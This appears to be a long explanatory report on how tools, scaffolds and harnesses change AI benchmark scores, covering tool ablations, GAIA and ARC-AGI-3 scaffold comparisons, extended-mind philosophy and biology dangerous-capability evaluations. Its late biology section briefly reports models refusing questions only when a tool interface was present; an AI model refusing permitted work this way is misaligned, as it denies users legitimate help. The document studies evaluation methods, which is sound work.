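In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images by writing and running code, for example to crop or edit a picture. In one example, an agent was asked what material a glove was made of. It ran a script that only displayed the original picture again, and then answered.

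The researchers compared DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which both use tools, with two alternatives each. One was the same model with a prompt that forbade code. The other was a model trained on data from the same source, but without examples of tool use. Between them, the alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

These percentages make tools look more dispensable than they were, because only one of the two alternatives had to be right, and one was a different model. The comparison with the same model is fairer. These are the percentages for items on which the model called a tool:

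| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

On these items, DeepEyesV2 without tools solved 85% of the problems it solved with them, and Thyme without tools solved 94%. The overlap for DeepEyesV2 is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but the conclusion still holds. With tools, the models lost about as many items as they gained.

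Guo and colleagues also tested which part of a tool call matters. They took finished transcripts and had the model answer again with either the code removed or its output blanked. On a set of chart questions, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% without the output and 80.2% without the code, so the output contributed very little. Writing the code may have helped the model reason, or the model may do worse on transcripts unlike its training data. An evaluator can run the same test on any system whose transcripts can be edited and rerun.

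Both models are small, and they could answer many of the questions just by looking. Tools probably matter much more for a task like multiplying 15-digit numbers, which models rarely manage directly and a calculator does perfectly.

### How Beacon defines the effect of tools

Wang and colleagues try to reduce the influence of chance. A model first answers each question five times with tools forbidden. The question counts as easy for that model if at least four answers are right, and as hard if at most one is. They set aside the questions in between. The model then answers every question five more times with tools permitted, and they calculate two measures:

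- Tool-Gain is the share of all these later answers that used a tool and got a hard question right.
- Tool-Harm is the share that used a tool and got an easy question wrong.

The effect of tools is Tool-Gain minus Tool-Harm. With 100 questions, there are 500 later answers. If the model used a tool and solved a hard question in 60 of them, and used a tool but failed an easy question in 20, Tool-Gain is 60/500, or 12%, Tool-Harm is 20/500, or 4%, and the effect is 8 percentage points.

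These are the averages over five image benchmarks, in per cent. Wang and colleagues trained the Beacon model to call tools mainly when it needs them.

| Model | Accuracy, tools permitted | Accuracy, tools forbidden | Tool-Gain | Tool-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 47.6 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 45.7 | 44.9 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| CodeV | 47.2 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Metis | 52.2 | 52.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
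| Beacon | 53.5 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

Thyme and DeepEyesV2 both gained less than one point of accuracy from tools, but for different reasons. Thyme called a tool in only 4% of its answers to hard questions, so its tools had little chance to help. DeepEyesV2 called one almost every time, even on easy questions, and its losses cancelled most of its gains.

The measures still include some luck. A question counts as hard if the model gets at most one of five answers right, and a model that guesses among four options has a 63% chance of doing so. If it then makes a useless tool call and guesses again, it will be right a quarter of the time, and each correct guess adds to Tool-Gain. A second set of five answers without tools would show how often the model gets hard questions right by luck.

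### Two models and two scaffolds

Tools are only one part of a scaffold. To compare whole scaffolds, an evaluator can run several models on each of them. In this second invented example, the scores are percentages of items solved:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Strong model | 60 | 95 | 35 |
| Gain from the strong model | 40 | 45 | |

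The strong model scores 40 points higher than the weak one on scaffold A and 45 points higher on scaffold B, so the average model effect is 42.5 points. Switching from scaffold A to B adds 30 points for the weak model and 35 for the strong one, so the average scaffold effect is 32.5 points. The interaction is the 5-point difference between those two gains.

Now suppose a company replaces the weak model on scaffold A with the strong model on scaffold B, and the score rises by 75 points, from 20 to 95. If it changes the model first, the model adds 40 points and the scaffold 35. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 30 and the model 45. The 5 points of interaction go to whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 42.5 points for the model and 32.5 for the scaffold, which add up to 75, but splitting the interaction equally is a convention with no support in the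 data.

The choice hardly matters with only 5 points at stake, but it matters a great deal if a tool is useless without a capable model. For example, a weak model that can't write code might score 0 on long multiplications with or without a Python interpreter, while a strong model scores 0 without the interpreter and 100 with it. If the model is upgraded first, the upgrade adds nothing and the interpreter then adds 100 points. If the interpreter comes first, it adds nothing and the upgrade adds 100. Averaging the two orders gives each change 50 points, although neither change adds 50 points in either order.

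The interaction also depends on the scale. Scaffold B adds more percentage points to the strong model's score (35, against 30 for the weak model), but it multiplies the weak model's score by 2.5 and the strong model's by only about 1.6. It is best to publish all four scores so that readers can make whichever comparison they need.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran this kind of experiment with five models and three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, switched off reasoning for every model, and allowed three attempts at each question.

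ReAct, the simplest of the scaffolds, is a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and using tools. The second scaffold has the model play three roles: a planner, an actor that carries out the steps and a rater that decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. These are the percentages correct on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software fault cut short:

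| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Opus's score varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, more than the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 when both used ReAct. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap.

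The 28-point gap leaves out the runs that hit the fault, which affected only Claude models. For Opus, it affected 43 of the 258 runs with three roles and none with ReAct. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. That understates the scaffold's contribution, but leaving them out may overstate it, because the fault tended to occur in long runs, which probably involved harder questions. The true gap is likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

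The other qualification is that ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so its lower scores may partly reflect its tools rather than its loop. The two newer scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them a cleaner comparison, and which of them was better depended on the model. Haiku scored 26 points higher with three roles than with a plan made in advance, Gemini scored 11 points lower, and Opus's two scores differed by only about one point.

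### Why Corral found almost no scaffold effect

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built Corral, a set of simulated laboratories covering eight areas, such as molecular simulation, circuit analysis and identifying chemicals in a solution. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds each, more than 25,000 times in total, and calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained.

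The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, and the task and its breadth accounted for 30.1%. The paper's summary attributes 41.4% to the underlying model, but in the analysis that figure is the share for the model's reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from separate test questions in each area.

Shares like these depend on how different the compared options are. In the invented example above, the scaffold accounts for 37% of the variation among the four scores. If scaffold B were so similar to A that the weak model scored 22 with it and the strong model scored 63, the share would fall to 0.4%, even though better scaffolds might exist.

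Corral compared two similar scaffolds, ReAct and a standard tool-calling interface. Both let the model act, read the result and continue. The models differed much more, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. Corral is good evidence that switching between these two common scaffolds makes little difference on these tasks. It doesn't support the broader conclusion of Ríos-García and colleagues that progress will require better models rather than more work on scaffolds, because they tested no scaffold with a planner, a checker or a different kind of memory.

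### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

The largest recent gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are the scores and total costs for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, at four levels of reasoning effort:

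| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The adapter's effect depended strongly on reasoning effort. It added 60 points at medium effort and 36 at maximum effort, so no single figure describes its contribution. Extra reasoning raised the score by 24 points on the standard harness but made no clear difference with the adapter, where there was almost no room to improve. More effort also cost less, because the model solved the games in fewer moves.

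Both the adapter and the model were necessary for Astra's near-perfect score. In July 2026, a similar change of harness raised the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. These numbers don't support the headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), published on the news site The Next Web.

OpenAI made that change because it thought the official harness was limiting its model's performance, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026) describes two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000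 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

A scaffold can do more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of that gain may come from second attempts, since they reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. A fair ablation would apply the same rerun rule to the official harness.

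### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Evaluators who compare models have to choose between running them all on one scaffold and giving each model the scaffold that suits it best. On ARC-AGI-3 the choice changes the picture completely. These are the scores that Faisal reports for the strongest models of late 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
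| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness but has no adapter score, so we cannot tell which of the three does best under its preferred conditions.

If every model runs on the same scaffold, a difference in scores can't come from one team having put more work into its prompts and tools. A common scaffold also lets evaluators track progress from one model to the next. Starace argues that when two models run on different scaffolds, their scores are nearly uninterpretable as a comparison of the models.

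But a common scaffold can suit some models much better than others. In the GAIA experiment, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7 points when both used ReAct, but lost by 4 when both planned first. OpenAI raised a similar objection to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discards reasoning and so penalizes models that depend on it. The result is weak evidence of how such a model performs in products that preserve its reasoning.

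Giving each model its best scaffold comes closer to showing what it can achieve, but the score then depends on how much effort went into finding that scaffold. A developer with a large engineering team may find a better scaffold than an outside evaluator, and may also build in help that works only on that benchmark. Trying several scaffolds and reporting the best result also biases the score upward. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 4 points, the highest of the three will be about 3 points too high on average. Choosing the scaffold on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

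The choice of scaffold should depend on the purpose of the test. Using the same scaffold for both models is better for studying what changed between them. The best available scaffold is better for estimating what a system could do in practice, which is usually the aim in tests for dangerous capabilities. Where the budget allows, both scores are worth publishing, along with the cost of each and how much work went into adapting the scaffold. An evaluator with little extra budget should follow Starace's suggestion of running one alternative scaffold, which is often enough to show whether the main result depends on the original scaffold.

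## Deciding whether success with tools is the model's own ability

In an ablation, a model might solve none of 100 long multiplications without a calculator and all of them with one. People who accept both scores can still disagree about whether the model can multiply, because they define a model's ability differently. On the unaided view, only what the model does without tools counts. On the tool-use view, choosing, writing and checking a tool call is also an ability of the model. On the system view, only the model and its tools together have capabilities worth measuring.

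### The case for each view

The best argument for the unaided view is that anyone can move the tool from one model to another. If the same calculator makes a second model equally good at multiplication, and both models fail without it, the skill seems to belong to the calculator. Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe this intuition in *The Extended Mind*, although they argue for a very different conclusion. They use the term "Naked Mind" for the package of resources that a thinker can bring to any task in any environment. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), a theoretical study of tool use, uses the same idea to define competence as the performance that remains after someone takes the tool away.

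However, we don't usually hold people to this standard. We say that someone can multiply even if they need paper to multiply two 15-digit numbers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a similar worry that researchers may overlook people's slips on grammar tests but expect near-perfect scores from models. Reasoning tokens are the closest thing a model has to paper, so an unaided test should usually allow them, unless the claim is about direct answers.

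Under the tool-use view, success with a code interpreter counts as the model's own ability because the model has to recognize that a question needs an exact count, write a program to get it, and notice if the result is absurd. Models differ in how well they do this, and the differences are visible in their logs. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined transcripts from benchmarks that models have largely solved. In some domains, a model's tool interactions contained information about its capability, while its messages did not. But using a tool well is a different skill from the one the tool replaces, so typing 4837 × 2918 into a calculator shows very little about whether someone can multiply.

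Clark and Chalmers supply the main philosophical argument for the system view. Players of the video game Tetris can rotate a falling piece in their heads in about a second, or with a button in about 0.3 seconds. They often press the button to find out whether the piece fits, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers compare the button to an imagined brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. They extend the argument to memory with Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. In their view, Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't currently thinking about.

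Language models give the system view some extra support because the network never runs on its own. It needs a tokenizer and a program that picks each token from the scores the network gives to its whole vocabulary. Every test of a "model" therefore tests some system, and where the model ends is partly a matter of convention. A sensible convention is to count whatever stays the same in every use as part of the model, which usually includes the tokenizer but not a calculator.

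Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, make the best-known objection to Clark and Chalmers's theory of the extended mind. They argue that being connected to something doesn't make a thing part of it, just as the nerve cells that activate a muscle are not part of the muscle. They joke that, on Clark and Chalmers's theory, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the theory against this objection. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that Clark and Chalmers's argument is fallacious, but they add that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it does with meanings.

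Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he constantly relies on it, can consult it easily and automatically accepts what it says. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people who use language models well don't automatically accept the output, so the model is something they consult and not part of their minds. The same problem arises when a model uses a tool, because checking the result is good tool use but makes the tool less like Otto's notebook.

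An evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a Python interpreter is part of a mind. Even if Adams and Aizawa are right, a model with an interpreter can reliably count letters, and this ability of the system is worth measuring. Their objection does weaken the stronger claim that a skill automatically belongs to the model if the system succeeds.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or fails from nerves despite knowing the material.

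Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are quick to question a model's successes but tend to treat its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. They call this treatment of failures auxiliary oversight, because it ignores obstacles unrelated to that ability. For example, a model may do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The question requires an explicit judgement, which isn't part of knowing grammar. Other obstacles are too little computation before the answer and interference from a competing process inside the network.

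*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, prompt format and context length among the factors that can affect performance. Whether tokenization is merely an obstacle depends on the ability being measured. If the evaluator wants to know whether a model can count, hidden letters are an irrelevant difficulty, and separating them with commas is a fair way to remove it. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the model knows which letters are in "cinnamon", the commas give away the answer. A model that fails to count the letters in a word may therefore be able to count but not know how the word is spelled.

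The main difficulty with this approach is deciding which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter analogies, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as people on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models can't do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

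Millière and Rathkopf also treat counting as an auxiliary demand here, but finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of solving the analogy. If a model's defenders can call any missing step auxiliary, no failure will ever count against the model. Under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal success. Applying this usually requires looking inside the model, which most evaluators can't do.

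They also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's method because people would use a different one. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure is competent at addition, while one that looks up memorized sums is not, because it can't handle new sums. So the fact that people don't count letters by writing Python is no reason to dismiss a model that does. How much of the method came from the model is a separate question.

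### When a correct answer is evidence of a capability

An old idea in philosophy is that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. In a version for language models, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. To decide whether an output is an attempt, which doesn't require intention, the evaluator checks whether the answer changes when something relevant changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does.

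Suppose we tell a model to answer 57 to every question, then ask it for 23 + 34. Its answer is correct, but it would also answer 57 if we asked for 24 + 34, so the correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. Similarly, if a model can count letters, its answer should change when we change "strawberry" to "strawbery", but not when we reword the question.

This account deals well with luck and memorized answers, and it lets evaluators test each model under the conditions that suit it best. Its main weakness appears when models use tools. If the permitted conditions include a calculator, almost any model that can copy two numbers counts as able to multiply. The check for relevant changes doesn't help, because the calculator's answers change correctly with the numbers. The evaluator also has to know whether the model or the tool supplied the method.

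### Four ways to get help

The amount of help a model receives varies a great deal:

| Case | What the model supplies | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its own counting code | The decision to use code, and the method | The letters, and exact execution |
| The model calls a general calculator | The numbers and the operation | The method of calculation, and its execution |
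| The model calls a specialist tool | A correct request | An expert's method, and its execution |
| The scaffold intercepts the question | Nothing | The whole answer |

**The model writes its own code.** Suppose the model writes a loop that goes through "strawberry" and adds 1 for every r. The model chose the method, and Python only carries it out. But the model doesn't need to know how to spell the word, because it can copy the word's tokens into the program and the software that converts tokens back into text supplies the letters. A correct count is therefore good evidence that the model can program, but almost no evidence that it can spell. If the model uses Python's built-in counting function instead of a loop, the counting method also comes from Python's developers, and the model only needs to know which function to use.

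How much of the work the model does itself depends on the question as well as the tool. A model with a calculator only has to copy the problem if the question is a plain multiplication, but if it is a word problem about the cost of tiling a floor, the model also has to work out which numbers to multiply, which may be the hardest part.

**The model calls a specialist tool.** *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert 2026, published by Anthropic) describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. The 120 requests covered 40 pathogens and specified details such as the host, place, date and sequence length. The researchers had checked by hand how many sequences each request should return.

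When left to choose their own method, the agents averaged between 16.9% and 91.3% accuracy. Their results were also inconsistent. For a request that should have returned 266 Ebola sequences, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts. When the researchers used the results to estimate when the 2014 outbreak began, they got 1922 from one of the incomplete sets.

The researchers then gave the agents gget virus, a program they had developed with staff at the database. Much of the database's filtering works only through its website. The program reproduces this filtering by combining several data services, downloading large results in batches and checking some filters itself. It is deterministic, meaning it always processes the same request in the same way. With the program, every agent scored above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%.

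Luebbert's team supplied the method, so the agents only had to translate a researcher's question into the right filters. That still takes some skill, but the differences between models became much smaller. The 99.7% score is therefore strong evidence of what a virologist could get done with GPT-5.5 and this program, but it is little help in judging whether GPT-5.5 could have worked out how to search the database.

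The comparison doesn't measure unaided ability either. In the Ebola example, Sonnet 4 could already search the web and run code, so the new program replaced a method the agent had to devise with one experts had built. In one of its 360 attempts, GPT-5.5 found and used gget virus by itself, which gave it its only correct answer to that question. Finding the tool was the model's own achievement, but one success in 360 attempts doesn't show that it can do so reliably.

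**The scaffold intercepts the question.** A developer could add a rule that recognizes "How many r's are in...?", counts the letters and replies before the model receives anything. The system can then count letters, but the model contributes nothing, so replacing it with the weakest one available wouldn't change the answers. If the rule only put spaces between the letters and passed the question on, the model would do the counting using the spelling supplied by the scaffold.

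*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes between resources that supply a finished result, those that store a result the model produced, and those that do part of the reasoning. A calculator does work the model hasn't done, while the adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 mostly stored work the model had already done. Removing either kind of resource can greatly lower a score, so the drop alone doesn't show which kind of help the resource gave. A model that loses its stored reasoning may still have the ability being tested but be unable to use it.

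### A calculator inside the network

A tool can be built into the model itself. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) adds a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, just after one of its first layers. One small trained component reads the numbers and the operation from the network's internal activity, hand-written code does the arithmetic, and a second trained component feeds the result back into the network. Llama's original weights stay fixed.

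On a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, the modified model got 99% of multiplications right. A version with the same number of added parameters and the same training data, but no calculator, got 22%. The model with the calculator writes no reasoning and makes no tool calls, so its log would look the same as that of a model that had learned to multiply.

Dietz and Klakow's built-in calculator is close to Clark and Chalmers's brain implant, and it is awkward for the unaided view. If only location mattered, moving a calculator inside the network would make success with it the model's own ability. In one sense it does, because the modified network can multiply wherever it runs. But the network learned in training only to read the numbers and use the result, while Dietz and Klakow supplied the multiplication. Researchers studying what language models learn about arithmetic would have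 to exclude this model, and they would need to know how it was built to recognize that.

Even a perfect calculator didn't remove the effect of tokenization. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so the last digit of 123456789 is third in its token, but the last digit of 12345678 is second. Training often failed when the calculator stored numbers aligned on their last digit, as people write them in columns. Aligning them on the first digit solved the problem because each digit then had a fixed place within the tokens.

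### Learning to do without the tool

A tool can also teach a model a skill that the model later uses without the tool. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. At first it could call programs that read text, extract data from charts and locate objects. Over the first 500 of 600 training steps, the researchers gradually stopped answering its calls. When a call went unanswered, the model had to write its prediction of the program's output, and it was rewarded for matching the real output, which it wasn't shown.

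After training, the model averaged 74.3 without any tools, compared with 70.8 for a model given ordinary training without tools from the same starting point. It also beat the original model on three benchmarks, even when both had up to 256 attempts at each question. If training had only made existing abilities easier to bring out, the original should have caught up with enough attempts, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gained new abilities. That is plausible, but the second comparison doesn't show that the tools were responsible, because the original model had none of the extra training.

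The method works only when the information reaches the model. Image models often receive a reduced version of a picture, so the researchers checked whether each program could still find the answer in that version. They also looked at ordinary training with tools, where the tools are not gradually withdrawn. When the evidence survived in the reduced picture, this training at its peak enabled the model to answer 19% of the questions without a tool, not counting those that a model trained without tools also got right. When the evidence was lost, the figure was about 2%.

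Tokenization also hides detail, but a model can learn which letters a token stands for because they are always the same. It has no such way to recover a blurred number on a sign, which could have been anything.

A skill the model keeps when the tool is removed is the model's own, even if the model learned it by using the tool. *Map Users and Mapmakers* makes a similar point about people, who can understand and use concepts they learned from others without rediscovering them.

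### Matching the test to the claim

None of the three views is right for every purpose, so the evaluator should first decide what claim the score is meant to support:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model has learned the letters in its tokens | Direct answers about unfamiliar words, without tools |
| The model can work out the answer itself | Written reasoning allowed, without tools |
| The model can program a solution | A general code interpreter with no ready-made solution, and a log of the code |
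| A user can get the job done | The system the user would have, with all its tools |

To claim that a model has learned or understood something, researchers need to test it without tools. Even if they use new questions to guard against memorized answers, they can't rule out a built-in calculator like Dietz and Klakow's without information about the model's design.

Claims about what a user can accomplish should be tested with the same tools the user would have. For a virologist who wants a complete set of Ebola sequences, it doesn't matter whether the model or gget virus handles the database search. But a laboratory without gget virus can't expect 99.7% accuracy, and a test without it would underestimate what a laboratory that has it can do. The same applies to risk thresholds that depend on what someone could do with a model's help.

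## Testing for dangerous capabilities when tools are available

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Testing without tools can miss a capability that the model would have with a single call to a code interpreter, while testing with an elaborate scaffold can overstate how much the model would help a real user.

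The first error can be large even when the model's weakness looks small, because copying mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose a task has five steps, each step requires copying a string exactly, and any mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it completes the task 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A short script could compare each copy with the original and ask for a second attempt after a mistake. Since the chance of failing twice in a row is 1%, the model would then get each step right 99% of the time and complete the task 95% of the time.

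The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures at different steps are independent. If the model fails on the same 10% of strings at every step, it completes 90% of tasks without any script, and second attempts don't help. Evaluators therefore need to test the whole chain as well as the separate steps.

Bioinfoysis, a scaffold for analysing biological data, illustrates the second error. It has 78 "skills", which are written procedures for recurring jobs such as choosing a statistical method or checking an intermediate file. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives its scores with GPT-5.4 on BixBench, a set of 205 questions about research data. The system scored 79.0% with all its skills, 60.0% without the 48 biological ones and 42.4% with none. Treating 79.0% as a measure of GPT-5.4 alone would credit the model with a good deal of DeepAutonomy's expertise.

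But 42.4% is a poor estimate too. According to the same report, another agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% on the same benchmark, about six points below the full Bioinfoysis system. Removing a part from a scaffold designed around it can leave an agent weaker than one built without that part, so the ablation mainly shows how much Bioinfoysis depends on its skills.

### What tools add in biology tests

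In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, first without tools and then with web search and code execution. The tasks include 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences and 14 about planning a cloning experiment. Tools substantially raised scores on both kinds of question and narrowed the score gaps between models.

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* has figures for four newer models on the 400 sequence questions. These are the percentages correct:

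| Model | Model alone | With Bioinfoysis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.75 | 75.00 | 10.25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.50 | 66.00 | 30.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.75 | 69.25 | 34.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.61 | 68.50 | 36.89 |

The gap between the best and worst model fell from 33 percentage points to 9. We can't attribute all of this change to code execution, because Bioinfoysis also adds planning, memory, search and written skills. DeepAutonomy was testing its own system, and its abstract gives lower averages than its results table. The effect is in the same direction as the one Laurent and colleagues found.

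The narrowing makes sense if the weaker models were losing many of their points on exact operations, like those in SubTokenTest's sequence task. A program carries out such operations equally well for every model. Laurent and colleagues found that tools especially helped with questions involving calculation, such as the proportion of certain letters in a sequence. All the models did worst on questions that required finding or changing a particular stretch of a longer sequence.

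Exact string handling remains fragile even with tools. A script can read a sequence directly from a file, but if the sequence is in the prompt, the model has to copy it into the script, and one wrong letter can spoil the result. Laurent and colleagues found that most models did marginally better with sequences in the prompt. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, when they had tools, did better on the cloning tasks with files. The researchers attributed this to the length of the sequences, which often ran to 3,000 letters or more, but 14 questions provide only weak evidence. The models did very badly when they had to fetch the sequence from a database. The way a test supplies its sequences can therefore determine whether it mostly measures copying, searching or biology.

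Tools don't narrow the gap between models on every kind of task. On Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, which averages scores over the whole benchmark, five models scored between 32.5% and 40.4% without tools and between 47.1% and 60.9% with tools and high reasoning effort. The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened from 8 points to 14, and GPT-5.2 moved from fourth place to first. Since the second condition also changed the reasoning effort, the gains don't measure the effect of tools alone.

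Some biology tasks depend very little on tools. One part of the benchmark asks models to find the error in a laboratory protocol. With tools and high effort, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53.6% to 61.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 53.6% to 58.4%, according to Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* page. This part has 125 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the gains could be chance.

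Narrower differences make models harder to compare. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an openly released coding model, includes versions of two biology tests in which the model can use tools, but warns that high-quality tools "may mask differences in model performance in other contexts". Two systems that score 69% with the same scaffold may perform very differently for a user with a different scaffold or none.

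### The same biology with and without code

When a model does poorly on a biology benchmark that requires code, the score alone doesn't show whether it failed at the biology or the programming. *Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks that includes two matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires the model to run code.

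Here is a harmless, invented example of such a pair. The first question names a common DNA-cutting enzyme and asks which of three short sequences it would cut. The second asks for a script that finds where the same enzyme would cut a sequence in a file. Both require knowing which letters the enzyme recognizes. A model that gets only the first right probably knows the biology but can't apply it in code. The sequence in the file should also be short, so that the two versions don't differ in length as well.

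In DISSECT, some models that scored near the maximum without code scored near the bottom when the task required it. Their rankings could also reverse between the two versions. A single "biology score" would therefore depend on how much programming the test included. A low score on the code version could make a model look safe when it had the relevant knowledge and needed only a better scaffold.

Code tools also sometimes made results worse on tasks that were mostly reasoning, and some models refused a question when a tool interface was present but answered it without one. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and two pairs are too few to show how common any of this is. Building more pairs would be cheap compared with most biology evaluations, and it seems one of the more useful things a benchmark developer could do.

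### Biology or programming?

Comparisons with human experts raise the same question. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on practical laboratory work that they could do at a computer. In the fragment-design task, the agent had to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. In the robot task, it had to write a program for a liquid-handling robot to carry out a standard procedure for joining DNA.

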